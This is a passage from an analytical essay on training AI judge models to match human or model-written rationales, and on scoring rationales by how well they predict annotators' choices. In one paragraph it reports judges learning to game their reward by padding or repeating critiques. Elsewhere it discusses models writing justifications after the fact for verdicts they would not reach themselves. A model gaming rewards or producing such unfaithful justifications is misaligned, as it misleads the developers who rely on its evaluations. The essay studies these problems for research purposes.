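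Because the formula multiplies the two rewards, a judge that picks the right response for reasons the annotators never mentioned gets zero reward, as does a judge that picks the wrong one. But an unmatched reason at the end of the list does not lower the reward. In the first example, adding a sixth reason that matches no human point would leave the reward at 0.69, even if the reason were false. The formula therefore rewards reasons that match the annotators', and it penalises false reasons only when they push matching ones down the list.

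Both rewards seem necessary. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the judge with only the rationale reward, it began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasons.

### Results on HelpSteer3 and creative writing

The researchers measured how well a judge's reasons matched the human ones before and after training. They also used trained judges to train a chatbot, which they tested on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a benchmark usually judged by language models.

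| Judge's training | Match with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | Match with human reasons, creative writing | Chatbot's creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0 |
| Outcome and rationale | 0.37 | 0.25 | 69.1 |

Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons match the annotators' less closely, and the drop was larger in creative writing. Rationale reward raised the match well above the untrained judge's level on HelpSteer3, but only back to about that level in creative writing. The creative writing gain of 0.014 over the untrained judge comes from 207 pairs and is given without a margin of error, so it could be chance. The judge had learned from HelpSteer3's annotators, and different people annotated the creative writing, so most of what it learned may not have carried over.

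The creative-writing set should also be easy to match, because it includes only pairs on which the annotators agreed. (In an appendix, the researchers write instead that they resolved disagreements through review.) Even on these pairs, the trained judge recovered only a quarter of the annotators' points. The score doesn't show whether the judge missed most of what matters or whether there are many other good reasons for preferring the same text.

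Some of the creative-writing reasons aren't about taste. The researchers told annotators to focus on writing quality and completeness, "not factuality". But in one published example, an article about a new way of stimulating the eye lost mainly because of factual errors. It mistook the name of a device, Oz, for a professor's, cited the wrong journal and invented a research institute. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's improvement similarly came from requirements hidden in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which a judge can verify if it is trained to look for them.

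Their treatment of style is inconsistent. One of the seven flaws they list, "Style Only", covers reasons about format, length or tone, and they count a fall in such reasons as an improvement. But some of their references contain these reasons. One of the annotators' three points about a fighting-game character is that a response has inconsistent list formatting, and one of four points about a television series is that a response is too verbose. A judge that makes either point matches the annotators but may also be marked as flawed. Ana's complaint about the length of the necklace response would count as a flaw under their definition, though it is why she chose the other response.

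### Extending annotators' reasons to other data

Wang, Wang and colleagues first tested whether human reasons were needed to assess judges' critiques. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then compared two ways of predicting those labels. In the first, a language model assessed each critique directly. In the second, it picked out the core points in the critique and the annotators' comments and measured how much they overlapped.

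| Model doing the assessment | Direct assessment | Overlap with annotators' core points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

This is the best evidence that annotators' reasons contain something a model would otherwise miss. But the sample is so small that each critique accounts for two percentage points. If the researchers read the annotators' comments before labelling the critiques, the comparison is also biased towards finding overlap.

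Their reward is gentler than multiplying the two scores:

- R = −1 if the judge's output has the wrong format
- R = 0 if the verdict does not match the label
- R = 1 + λ × R_process if it does

R_process is 1 if the overlap is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The overlap is an F1 score, which balances the share of the judge's points that the annotators also made against the share of the annotators' points that the judge made. If each side makes two points and they share one, the overlap is exactly 0.5, so the judge gets no bonus but still gets 1 for the right verdict. On a subjective pair, a judge with a good reason that no annotator mentioned loses only the bonus.

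The researchers had human reasons for 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a second model to predict how much reward a critique would have earned if human reasons had been available. In effect, this model estimates whether a HelpSteer3 annotator would have made similar points. They applied it to mathematics, code and safety, and to 12,000 pairs from LitBench, where the labels come from readers' upvotes. Unlike HelpSteer3's annotators, those readers had no instructions about which criteria to put first. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' critiques may not transfer to groups with different preferences, such as people in other regions or cultures.

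The results fit that concern. Adding the rationale reward raised the judge's agreement with labels from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, but only from 65.4% to 65.8% on LitBench. On the two other writing benchmarks, agreement rose by one and two points. The published average over all seven benchmarks rises from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

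The judges also learned to exploit the reward. The researchers first rewarded a judge only for the share of the annotators' points it recovered, and it learned to produce as many critiques as possible. With the balanced score, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique, so the researchers had to tell the matching model to look for repetition.

The judge trained to match reference rationales also used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "clear", "engaging" and "comprehensive" less often, than a judge trained only on outcomes. Wang, Wang and colleagues see this as a move from superficial praise to real evaluation. That seems right when a response contains an error. But someone may prefer a story because it is engaging, and annotators who mostly write about faults will teach a judge to look for faults.

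Later systems rely more on models to write the references. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method for turning human critiques into criteria that developers can reuse on data with only labels. The key points came from people, but a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, built the reference criteria. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge writes criteria for each pair before applying them. It learns to do this from reference criteria that it sees only during training. The paper argues that a judge trained on outcomes alone can choose a winner by length or style and then write assessments to support that choice.

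Sun and colleagues train a judge without reference rationales. They score whether a rationale's claims are sound, whether it covers what matters and whether it supports the verdict, so the grader still has to decide what matters. Even when every judgement they sample has the right verdict, they train the judge to favour the ones with better rationales.

### References written after seeing the label

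Most preference datasets include no reasons, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write the reference rationales for R-Align, their training method. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' reviews into one judgement. The researchers told it to favour reviewers who pointed out objective errors over those who expressed a preference about tone or style, and never to mention that there were several reviewers.

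For data with labels only, the researchers gave Gemini-3-Pro the prompt, the two responses and the label, and told it to explain why the labelled response was better. It was to look for important differences first and, if it found none, to "explain how minor factors (tone, brevity, formatting) justify the GT label", where GT stands for ground truth.

Under these instructions, Gemini-3-Pro would have to give brevity as the reason if the necklace label favoured the short response, and thoroughness if it favoured the long one. It couldn't answer that the responses were tied, or that an annotator like Carla had picked one arbitrarily. The instructions also undermine the distinction that R-Align depends on. Lai and colleagues treat a judge's remark about a bulleted list as a wrong reason for preferring a sympathetic reply, but where two responses differ only in formatting, the reference rationale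 will be about formatting.

To grade a judge, another model identifies the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The researchers' prompt attributes the reference to a "human expert", although Gemini-3-Pro wrote it. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and its rationale passes, and 0 otherwise.

The three rewards treat the same judge quite differently:

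| Judge's output | Wang, Liu and colleagues | R-Align | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching reasons | up to 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, other reasons | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lai and colleagues call a verdict "spuriously correct" when it is right but its rationale fails the check. The table below gives the percentage of right verdicts that were spuriously correct on HelpSteer3 and on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, that have labels but no unified reasons.

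| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |
| RRM-32B, outcome only | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Outcome-only training increased the mismatch for Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks, as in the other studies. But for the smaller Qwen3-8B, it changed the mismatch rates by no more than about two points, and the rate on HelpSteer3 fell slightly.

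The researchers compared Gemini-3-Pro's grading with that of human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. Both decided whether each rationale was consistent with the reference, and they agreed well (an F1 score of 0.90). The annotators took the references as given, so the check shows that Gemini-3-Pro can compare two rationales, not that the references are right. It also used pairs from the one dataset where the references drew on human reviews.

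### Correlations that rest on seven reward models

Lai and colleagues also argue that how well a judge matches the references predicts the quality of the chatbot it is used to train. They used each judge to train the same chatbot, averaged the chatbot's scores on eight benchmarks, and compared these averages with two measures of the judge. Label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the averages. The fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the verdict matches and the rationale also passes, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

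These figures come from seven judges. Six are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in three versions each: untrained, trained on outcomes only, and trained with R-Align. The seventh is RRM-32B, which had ordinary label accuracy and the highest mismatch rates, and made the chatbot much worse. The correlations are different when recalculated from the published scores of the other six.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
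|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better than label accuracy on every benchmark, but label accuracy no longer looks useless, and one judge, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the difference. RRM-32B is a real failure that label accuracy missed, so it shouldn't be ignored, but a single case can't show how often such failures happen. The other six judges are also closely related, and with only six or seven data points, chance could strongly affect the results.

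### Whether strong models agree because the reasons are objective

Lai and colleagues take the strongest models' agreement with the references as a sign that the reasons are objective. If several careful people independently gave the same reason for a choice, that would be some evidence that the reason was good, and the same could be true of models.

The agreement extends across companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning matched the references slightly better than Google's own Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the references can't just reflect one company's house style. Agreement is also highest on RewardBench 2, which includes mathematics and questions of fact. The argument is probably right for pairs like these, because the models agree about a real error.

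Agreement between models from different companies may be weak evidence that a rationale is correct. The models learn from much of the same text, and increasingly from each other's output, so they may share habits of evaluation. Gemini-3-Pro matches the references best, with mismatch rates at most half those of the next model. We would expect this if the references partly reflect how Gemini-3-Pro tends to argue. A model is likely to agree with itself whether or not its reasons are objective.

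Strong models agree closely with a reference that a strong model wrote, but much less with one whose points come more directly from people. When Wang, Wang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's critiques on HelpSteer3 with what annotators had written, 26% of its right verdicts had flawed reasons. Against references that Gemini-3-Pro had merged from annotators' reviews, the figure was 12%. The two teams used different matching rules, which may explain part of the gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the strongest models recovered only about 40% of the annotators' points.

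The mismatch rates also leave out the pairs on which convergence fails most obviously, because Lai and colleagues compute them only from verdicts that match the label. On PPE-Preference, the four judges that best matched the references chose the labelled response on only 63% to 70% of pairs, and gave reasons for the opposite choice on the rest. These judges agreed with both the label and the reference on 59% to 64% of all pairs.

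### Asking for the opposite reference

A simple experiment would show how much a reference written after seeing the label depends on that label. Researchers would ask Gemini-3-Pro for two references for each pair of responses, using the same prompt but giving it the real label for one and the opposite label for the other. They could then compare the two references.

First, they could show both references to people who don't know the real label and ask them to find false statements and missing faults. For the prism question, the reference for the wrong answer would have to ignore or deny the arithmetic error, and a careful reader would notice. For the necklace pair, readers might find nothing wrong with either reference. The share of pairs on which readers could identify the false label, compared with 50% for guessing, would show how often the references contain more than the best case for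 one side.

Second, they could take judges that chose the unlabelled response and compare their rationales with the flipped references. If the mismatch rates were as low as the published ones, models would be giving the same arguments as one another for whichever response they chose, and that agreement would be no evidence that the response was better. If the mismatch rates were much higher, Lai and colleagues' argument would be stronger.

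There is already some indirect evidence. On PPE-Preference, Gemini-3-Pro chose the labelled response only 63% of the time when it acted as a judge, so for more than a third of the pairs it had to write a reference rationale for a response it would have rejected. The researchers trained other judges on reference rationales produced in the same way. Ye and colleagues' judge could also argue for either answer when given a hint.

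*Faithful or Fabricated?* reports a related result for small judges shown labels naming the source of each summary. Even when a label didn't change the verdict, a judge's explanation differed greatly from the one it gave without labels, with an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 for every model. This alone is weak evidence, because two explanations written without labels would also differ somewhat. In one of the five models, Mistral-7B, about 43% of the language also fitted the label, but in three others the figure was 10% or less. Labels can therefore shape explanations, but how much depends on the model. The judges were also comparing paraphrases, so they had little real difference to explain.

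The people reading the two references would need specific questions, because asking which rationale they preferred could reward the wrong qualities. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) studied which qualities of a rationale predict whether people choose it. The study used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and 80 questions from MT-Bench. Language models scored the rationales on twelve qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample. The researchers then trained a model to predict people's choices from the scores and measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

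Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Plausibility here means whether an explanation sounds right "regardless of truth". It was among the top five predictors on Chatbot Arena whoever did the scoring, but on MT-Bench only when GPT-4o did. The explanations were solutions to problems rather than judges' rationales, and the qualities overlap, since a correct solution usually sounds right too. But if plausibility still influences readers when they can check each step, it may well influence them more when they are comparing reasons for liking a poem. A popular vote could then select as the reference whichever rationale makes the label seem best justified.

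### Useful references and correct ones

A defender of these methods can point out that chatbots trained with them do better, which would be surprising if the references contained nothing but invented justifications. The creative-writing score of 69 against 62 is one example. R-Align's larger judge produced a chatbot that averaged 61.7 across the eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for outcome-only training. Wang, Wang and colleagues had four language models compare chatbots on Arena Hard, and their own chatbot won 52% of comparisons to 39% for the one trained with an outcome-only judge. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't win because of length.

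This is good evidence that references contain useful information. That information is easy to identify when a comparison can be checked. For example, an annotator who points out a calculation error shows the judge where to look, which may help it catch similar errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge improved its score from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively right.

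For matters of taste, a reference rationale could help train a judge even if it is incorrect. A judge trained only on outcomes tends to stop comparing the responses, but matching a reference that mentions specific details requires it to read both. Suppose the reference for the necklace pair attributes the short response's win to its second sentence, which the annotator never noticed. To match references like this, the judge must pay attention to individual sentences, and it may become better at finding differences that do matter.

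The reference could also raise the chatbot's scores by making it write in a way that other models rate highly. R-Align's larger judge produced gains over outcome-only training of 4.5 points on WildBench and 4.3 points on Arena Hard, where language models do the judging. The average gain was 1.2 points on the five benchmarks with answers or constraints that a program can check. If the models that score chatbots favour the same kinds of responses as Gemini-3-Pro, a chatbot trained to produce those responses will score well whether or not people like it more.

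Comparing these methods with outcome-only training can't show whether the benefit comes only from the references' specificity or also from the content of their reasons. A better control would train one judge on ordinary references and another on references that are equally specific but come from the wrong source. For subjective pairs, these could be the flipped references, rewritten as criticisms of the response that the label favours and paired with the original label. A judge trained on them would learn to examine details but would have the wrong reasons for its verdicts. If its chatbot improved as much as the other judge's, the benefit would come from specificity. If it improved much less, the content of the reasons would matter too, at least for the people or models doing the scoring.

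Even then, a reference rationale that helps on average may be wrong for a particular reader. A rationale that counts length heavily against the long necklace response could lead to a better chatbot for most users and still be wrong about Ben, who would have liked the extra factors.

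## Scoring a rationale by the choices it predicts

Ben's later choices would show whether a rationale is wrong about him, which suggests that a rationale is good if it helps predict what the same person, or the same group, will choose on new pairs. If Ana picked the short necklace response because she prefers short answers, she should usually pick short answers to other questions too. Applying this standard doesn't require anyone to trust her account of why she chose, or a model to write the reason she should have given.

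### Measuring the improvement

Log loss is a standard way to score predictions. Before the annotator chooses, a predictor assigns each response a probability. If it gave probability p to the response she then picks, its loss is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A predictor with no information gives each response 50% and loses exactly 1 bit per choice. The rationale's score is the average amount by which it lowers the loss on new pairs:

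Score = average of [log₂ P(choice | pair, rationale) − log₂ P(choice | pair)]

Suppose one rationale for an annotator's earlier choices is that she prefers shorter answers, and a rival is that she prefers warmer ones. In 20 new pairs, the first correctly predicts 16 of her choices and the second 14.

| Rationale | Probability given to the matching answer | Average loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
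| None | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "She prefers shorter answers" | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| "She prefers warmer answers" | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| "She nearly always prefers shorter answers" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| "She always prefers shorter answers" | 0.99 | 1.34 | −0.34 |

The three rationales about length match the same 16 choices, but the last one scores worse than no rationale because it makes the predictor confident in the wrong choice on the four exceptions. Unlike a count of matches, log loss therefore penalises overstatement.

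A rationale's score also depends on the predictor's defaults, and is higher when the rationale describes how the annotator's preferences differ from those the predictor assumes by default. Suppose most annotators prefer longer answers, so the predictor gives the longer one a probability of 0.7 by default. It would lose 1.49 bits per choice on this annotator. Adding the rationale that she prefers shorter answers would reduce that loss by 0.77 bits. Adding the rationale that she prefers accurate answers would barely reduce it, because the predictor already gives accurate answers a higher probability for everyone.

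With only twenty choices, someone tossing a coin would match 14 or more about 6% of the time. If a researcher tried ten worthless rationales that made unrelated predictions, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one did as well as the rationale about warmth. The researcher therefore has to settle on a rationale before looking at the choices that test it.

The evidence that "shorter" predicts her choices better than "warmer" is also weaker than it looks, because only pairs where the two rationales predict different choices can show which one predicts better. If the shorter answer was also the warmer one in 14 of the 20 pairs, the whole difference in score comes from the other six, where she picked the shorter answer four times and the warmer one twice.

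### Recovering principles from preference labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) already searches for reasons in this way. The researchers showed a language model pairs of texts, labelled with which text was preferred, and asked it to propose principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. The model then applied each principle to the data, voting for the first text, the second or neither. The researchers dropped principles that rarely applied or didn't help to reproduce the labels, and ranked the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few form a "constitution", which a model follows when it judges new pairs.

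The researchers first tested the method on small artificial datasets built from rules such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and the constitutions often came close to the real rules. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each labelled by four people, a constitution made hardly any difference because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. The researchers then reversed the labels and had GPT-4o derive a constitution from 65 pairs. On held-out pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the constitution and 66% with it. With more data, the figures were 34% and 61%.

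GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the constitutions that helped GPT-4o. A correct rationale can therefore score low because the predictor can't apply it. The annotator who liked the sound of "sizzle-hiss" may have named exactly what she will like in the next poem, but a model that can't tell which lines sound like what they describe can't use her rationale to predict her choice.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, learned features from the responses before using the preference labels. For each pair, they turned both responses into lists of numbers with a text-embedding model and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model named each feature, for example "uses emojis", by looking at pairs in which it was strong. The researchers then estimated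 how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, allowing for length.

They applied this to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively right answers, so the results mostly concern matters of taste. The features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. A few readable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

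Some annotators in one of the datasets, Community Alignment, also wrote down why they chose a response. The method never used these explanations, but 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four or so features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. This is encouraging, but an active feature only marks a way in which the two responses differ. The match shows that people tend to mention real differences, but it doesn't show that those differences decided their choices.

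*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared the styles of particular chatbots. GPT-4o read pairs of answers and proposed scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two other models placed each pair on every scale, and the researchers used these placements to predict which chatbot had written an answer and which answer people preferred. In Chatbot Arena comparisons of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the predictions were right about the chatbot 80% of the time but about people's preference only 61% of the time. Finding how two answers differ seems to be much easier than finding which differences matter to readers.

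A list of ten scales that GPT-4o wrote in advance also predicted about 61% of people's preferences. A predictor that was 61% accurate and equally confident in every choice would provide only about 0.04 bits of information per choice. Reported accuracy was higher for mathematics solutions (73%) and image captions (89%), but language models supplied those preferences, so these figures don't show how well the scales predict people's preferences.

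### Different reasons that predict the same choices

Findeis and colleagues warn that "multiple constitutions may explain the data equally well", and that they can't tell whether annotators used any of the principles. In the additive model, for example, two annotators can make the same choices for different reasons. Ana takes off 0.5 points per hundred words and adds 0.2 for each factor an answer covers. If every extra factor in a set of answers takes 60 words, each one lowers an answer's total by 0.1, because it adds 0.2 points and the extra length takes off 0.3. Gita doesn't mind length but finds a lot of factors confusing, so she takes off 0.1 for each one.

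Ana and Gita would make the same choice on every such pair, with the same strength of preference. "She likes having more factors, but not at this length" is true of Ana and false of Gita, yet it predicts Gita's choices on these pairs perfectly. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart, but an answer with extra words and no extra factors would, because Ana would like it less and Gita wouldn't care.

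People normally use common sense to rule out most rival explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, although her choice fits both explanations. A standard Bradley-Terry model that scores many features of each option has no information about which explanations are plausible, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally likely cause.

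The researchers tried to define a sense in which a rationale for a preference can be correct. A language model listed reasons for choosing between options in a domain and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each one from the other 19, using only these dimensions. The predictions were more accurate than those made with ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

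Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though, so the researchers also tested the ten unnamed dimensions along which the options varied most. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions and did worse on the dilemmas. A participant's film choices therefore supported the readable explanation no more than one that nobody could put into words. A reader may still have good reason to favour the named dimensions, but that reason comes from background knowledge about what people look for in a film.

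A wrong explanation can also keep predicting well if all the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. "They dislike answers about sustainability" and "they dislike irrelevant answers" predict the same choices on pairs like these, but different choices when a user asks how to cut their carbon emissions.

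### Editing one feature at a time

When two features always occur together, researchers can separate them by rewriting responses. For example, if the short answers are always the warm ones, researchers can make a warm answer longer without changing its tone, or make a short one colder.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the choices of reward models. They trained a language model to read a pair of responses and name specific behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score, such as answering the question before giving any context. A second model then added the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Training favoured explanations that passed both tests.

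They then tested the explanations on 300 new pairs in two ways. First, another language model read an explanation and picked the response that fitted it better. After training, the pick matched the reward model's preference 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the models involved. Second, they made both edits, and the scores moved in the expected directions only 38% to 48% of the time.

The gap is large because the first test is easy. It uses the pair that the explanation was written about, so it checks only whether the explanation fits the winner better than the loser. "Its word count is an even number" would pass for the long necklace response, because the short one has an odd word count. But adding a word to either response would presumably not change how much anyone liked it. Predicting choices on new pairs is a harder test, and would probably rule out the even-number explanation too.

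Edits often change more than one feature, as cutting the long necklace response would. In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scored response muddles the answer, mentioning that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly" before denying that they can. To make it more direct, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also made the response clearer about the facts, so we can't credit the whole rise to directness.

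Researchers can discard some bad edits automatically. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that edits responses by shortening them, removing formatting, cutting repetition or neutralising tone. The method rejects an edited response if it shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of prompt, if it changes the numbers. These checks would catch a rewrite that lost the answer, but not one that made a friendly reply slightly condescending.

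Such tests are also easier to run on a reward model than on a person. A reward model will score any number of versions of the same answer, but Ana would remember the necklace question and might guess why the answer was now shorter. Researchers could hide a few edited pairs among many ordinary ones. They could also show the versions to different people with similar tastes, but that would test a claim about the group rather than about Ana.

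### From a general tendency to a particular choice

The annotator who picked the shorter answer 16 times also picked the longer one four times. "She prefers shorter answers" is a fair description of her, but it doesn't explain those four choices. It may not explain all of the other 16 either, because one of the longer answers she rejected might have contained a mistake that would have put her off at any length. The predictive score can confirm a description of her standards without showing why she made any particular choice.

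A tendency may be irrelevant to the question. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt their answers to individual users, annotators judged whether each of a user's known attributes mattered for a given prompt. They marked only about 20% as relevant, while language models doing the same task marked 40% to 60%. A judge given Ana's tastes might therefore cite them too often, for example by attributing her choice between two programs to her dislike of long prose.

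A more specific rationale can close some of the gap. If the four exceptions were all answers to complicated questions, and the other 16 questions were simple, "she prefers short answers to simple questions and long answers to complicated ones" would match all 20 choices. A predictor that gave the matching choice a probability of 0.95 each time would lose only 0.07 bits per choice. But anyone can invent such a condition after seeing the exceptions, so the rationale should get that score only if it also predicts her choices on new pairs.

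Asking people about individual features can also narrow the possible explanations for their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collects preferences between features as well as between whole examples. In its example, a user who says she prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape may be implying that its weight doesn't matter, which a single choice between two mushrooms couldn't reveal. Her later choices can then test what she implied, so her explanation doesn't have to be taken as final.

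### Predictive reasons that nobody endorses

One of the reward models that He and colleagues studied compared two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. One answer reached 24 in two steps, and the other just stated that v is 4. Both are wrong, but the model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. The proposed explanation was that the first answer gives a step-by-step solution. This explanation passed both tests, since adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3 and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation is right about what influenced the score, but it is not a reason to prefer 24 to 4.

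Different people can make similar choices. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Where it applied, it matched about 57% of the labels on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Hardly any annotator would give excessive length as a reason for preferring a response. The rule "She picks whichever response is on the left" could also predict some people's choices very well.

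Such rationales are useful to a developer who wants to know what is in the data before training on it. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, often because people voted for an unsafe answer instead. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where this effect was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing gets 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. The rationale "users prefer answers that comply" correctly described the votes, and the researchers used it to choose which labels to reverse.

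One could ask people whether they endorse the reasons that predict their choices. After each choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed some participants statements about their tastes and let them keep or remove each one. This editing raised accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 points for moral dilemmas. For films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, well within chance, but participants clearly preferred the edited summaries of their tastes to the unedited ones. Letting people adjust the strength of each statement improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

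The result for films has at least two explanations. People may have described the films they would like to enjoy, which need not be the ones they pick. In that case, the less popular summary describes their behaviour just as well. Or the summaries may have captured real preferences that 20 choices were too few to reveal. Either way, a project can't infer how well a rationale predicts a person's choices from whether the person approves of it, or the reverse.

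### Whose choices a rationale predicts

"Shorter answers are better" doesn't predict any choices until someone specifies whose preferences it describes, because preferences differ widely between groups. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke helps a response win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurts it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about formatting. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points overall, but an estimated 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs.

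Suppose 82% of annotators favour lists, 18% favour paragraphs, and each annotator picks her favourite format 80% of the time. Lists then win 69% of all choices. The table compares the average loss, in bits per choice, of a predictor that uses only this 69% rate with that of a predictor that uses each annotator's favourite.

| Rationale | The 82% who favour lists | The 18% who favour paragraphs | Everyone |
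|---|---|---|---|
| "People prefer lists" | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| "This annotator prefers lists" or "this annotator prefers paragraphs" | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The general rationale looks acceptable on average, since its loss of 0.89 bits is lower than the 1 bit lost by guessing. But for the minority it is considerably worse than guessing. Naming the person greatly reduces the minority's loss without increasing the majority's. The improvement in practice was smaller. When Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight for formatting, based on up to 16 of the annotator's conversations, AUROC rose by at most about 1.1%. Responses differ in many other ways, and often don't differ in format at all.

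To test a separate rationale for each group of readers, researchers would have to sort annotators into groups beforehand, using the annotators' other choices or by asking what they wanted. If "people who want a quick answer" just means the annotators who picked the short necklace response, the rationale can't be wrong about that pair, so it predicts nothing there.

Some judges now target individuals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates a particular evaluator's preferences using examples from that person. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, and each fitted its own user's labels better than the other user's. But they had only 9 labels from one user and 12 from the other, so they tested each constitution on the labels they had derived it from. The results show that the two users' labels differ, but not yet that either constitution would predict its user's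 next choice.

Annotators may also have reasons too similar to tell apart. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to write explanations as a particular annotator would, then had another model try to match each explanation to the right one of four annotators. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, even the best systems did only moderately better than chance, because the four annotators often wrote about the same evidence. A rationale that names one person may then be equally true of the others, and could name the group instead without losing anything.

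Most preference data can't support even that much. If a dataset contains one label on the necklace pair and no record of who gave it, we can't identify any other choices by that person to predict, so "She prefers short answers" and "she wanted to finish quickly" both remain guesses. The label can still help test a claim about the whole pool, such as that most annotators prefer short answers to simple questions, but not a claim about why this annotator chose as she did. An anonymous identifier beside each label, like those in Community Alignment, would connect her choices without revealing who she is.
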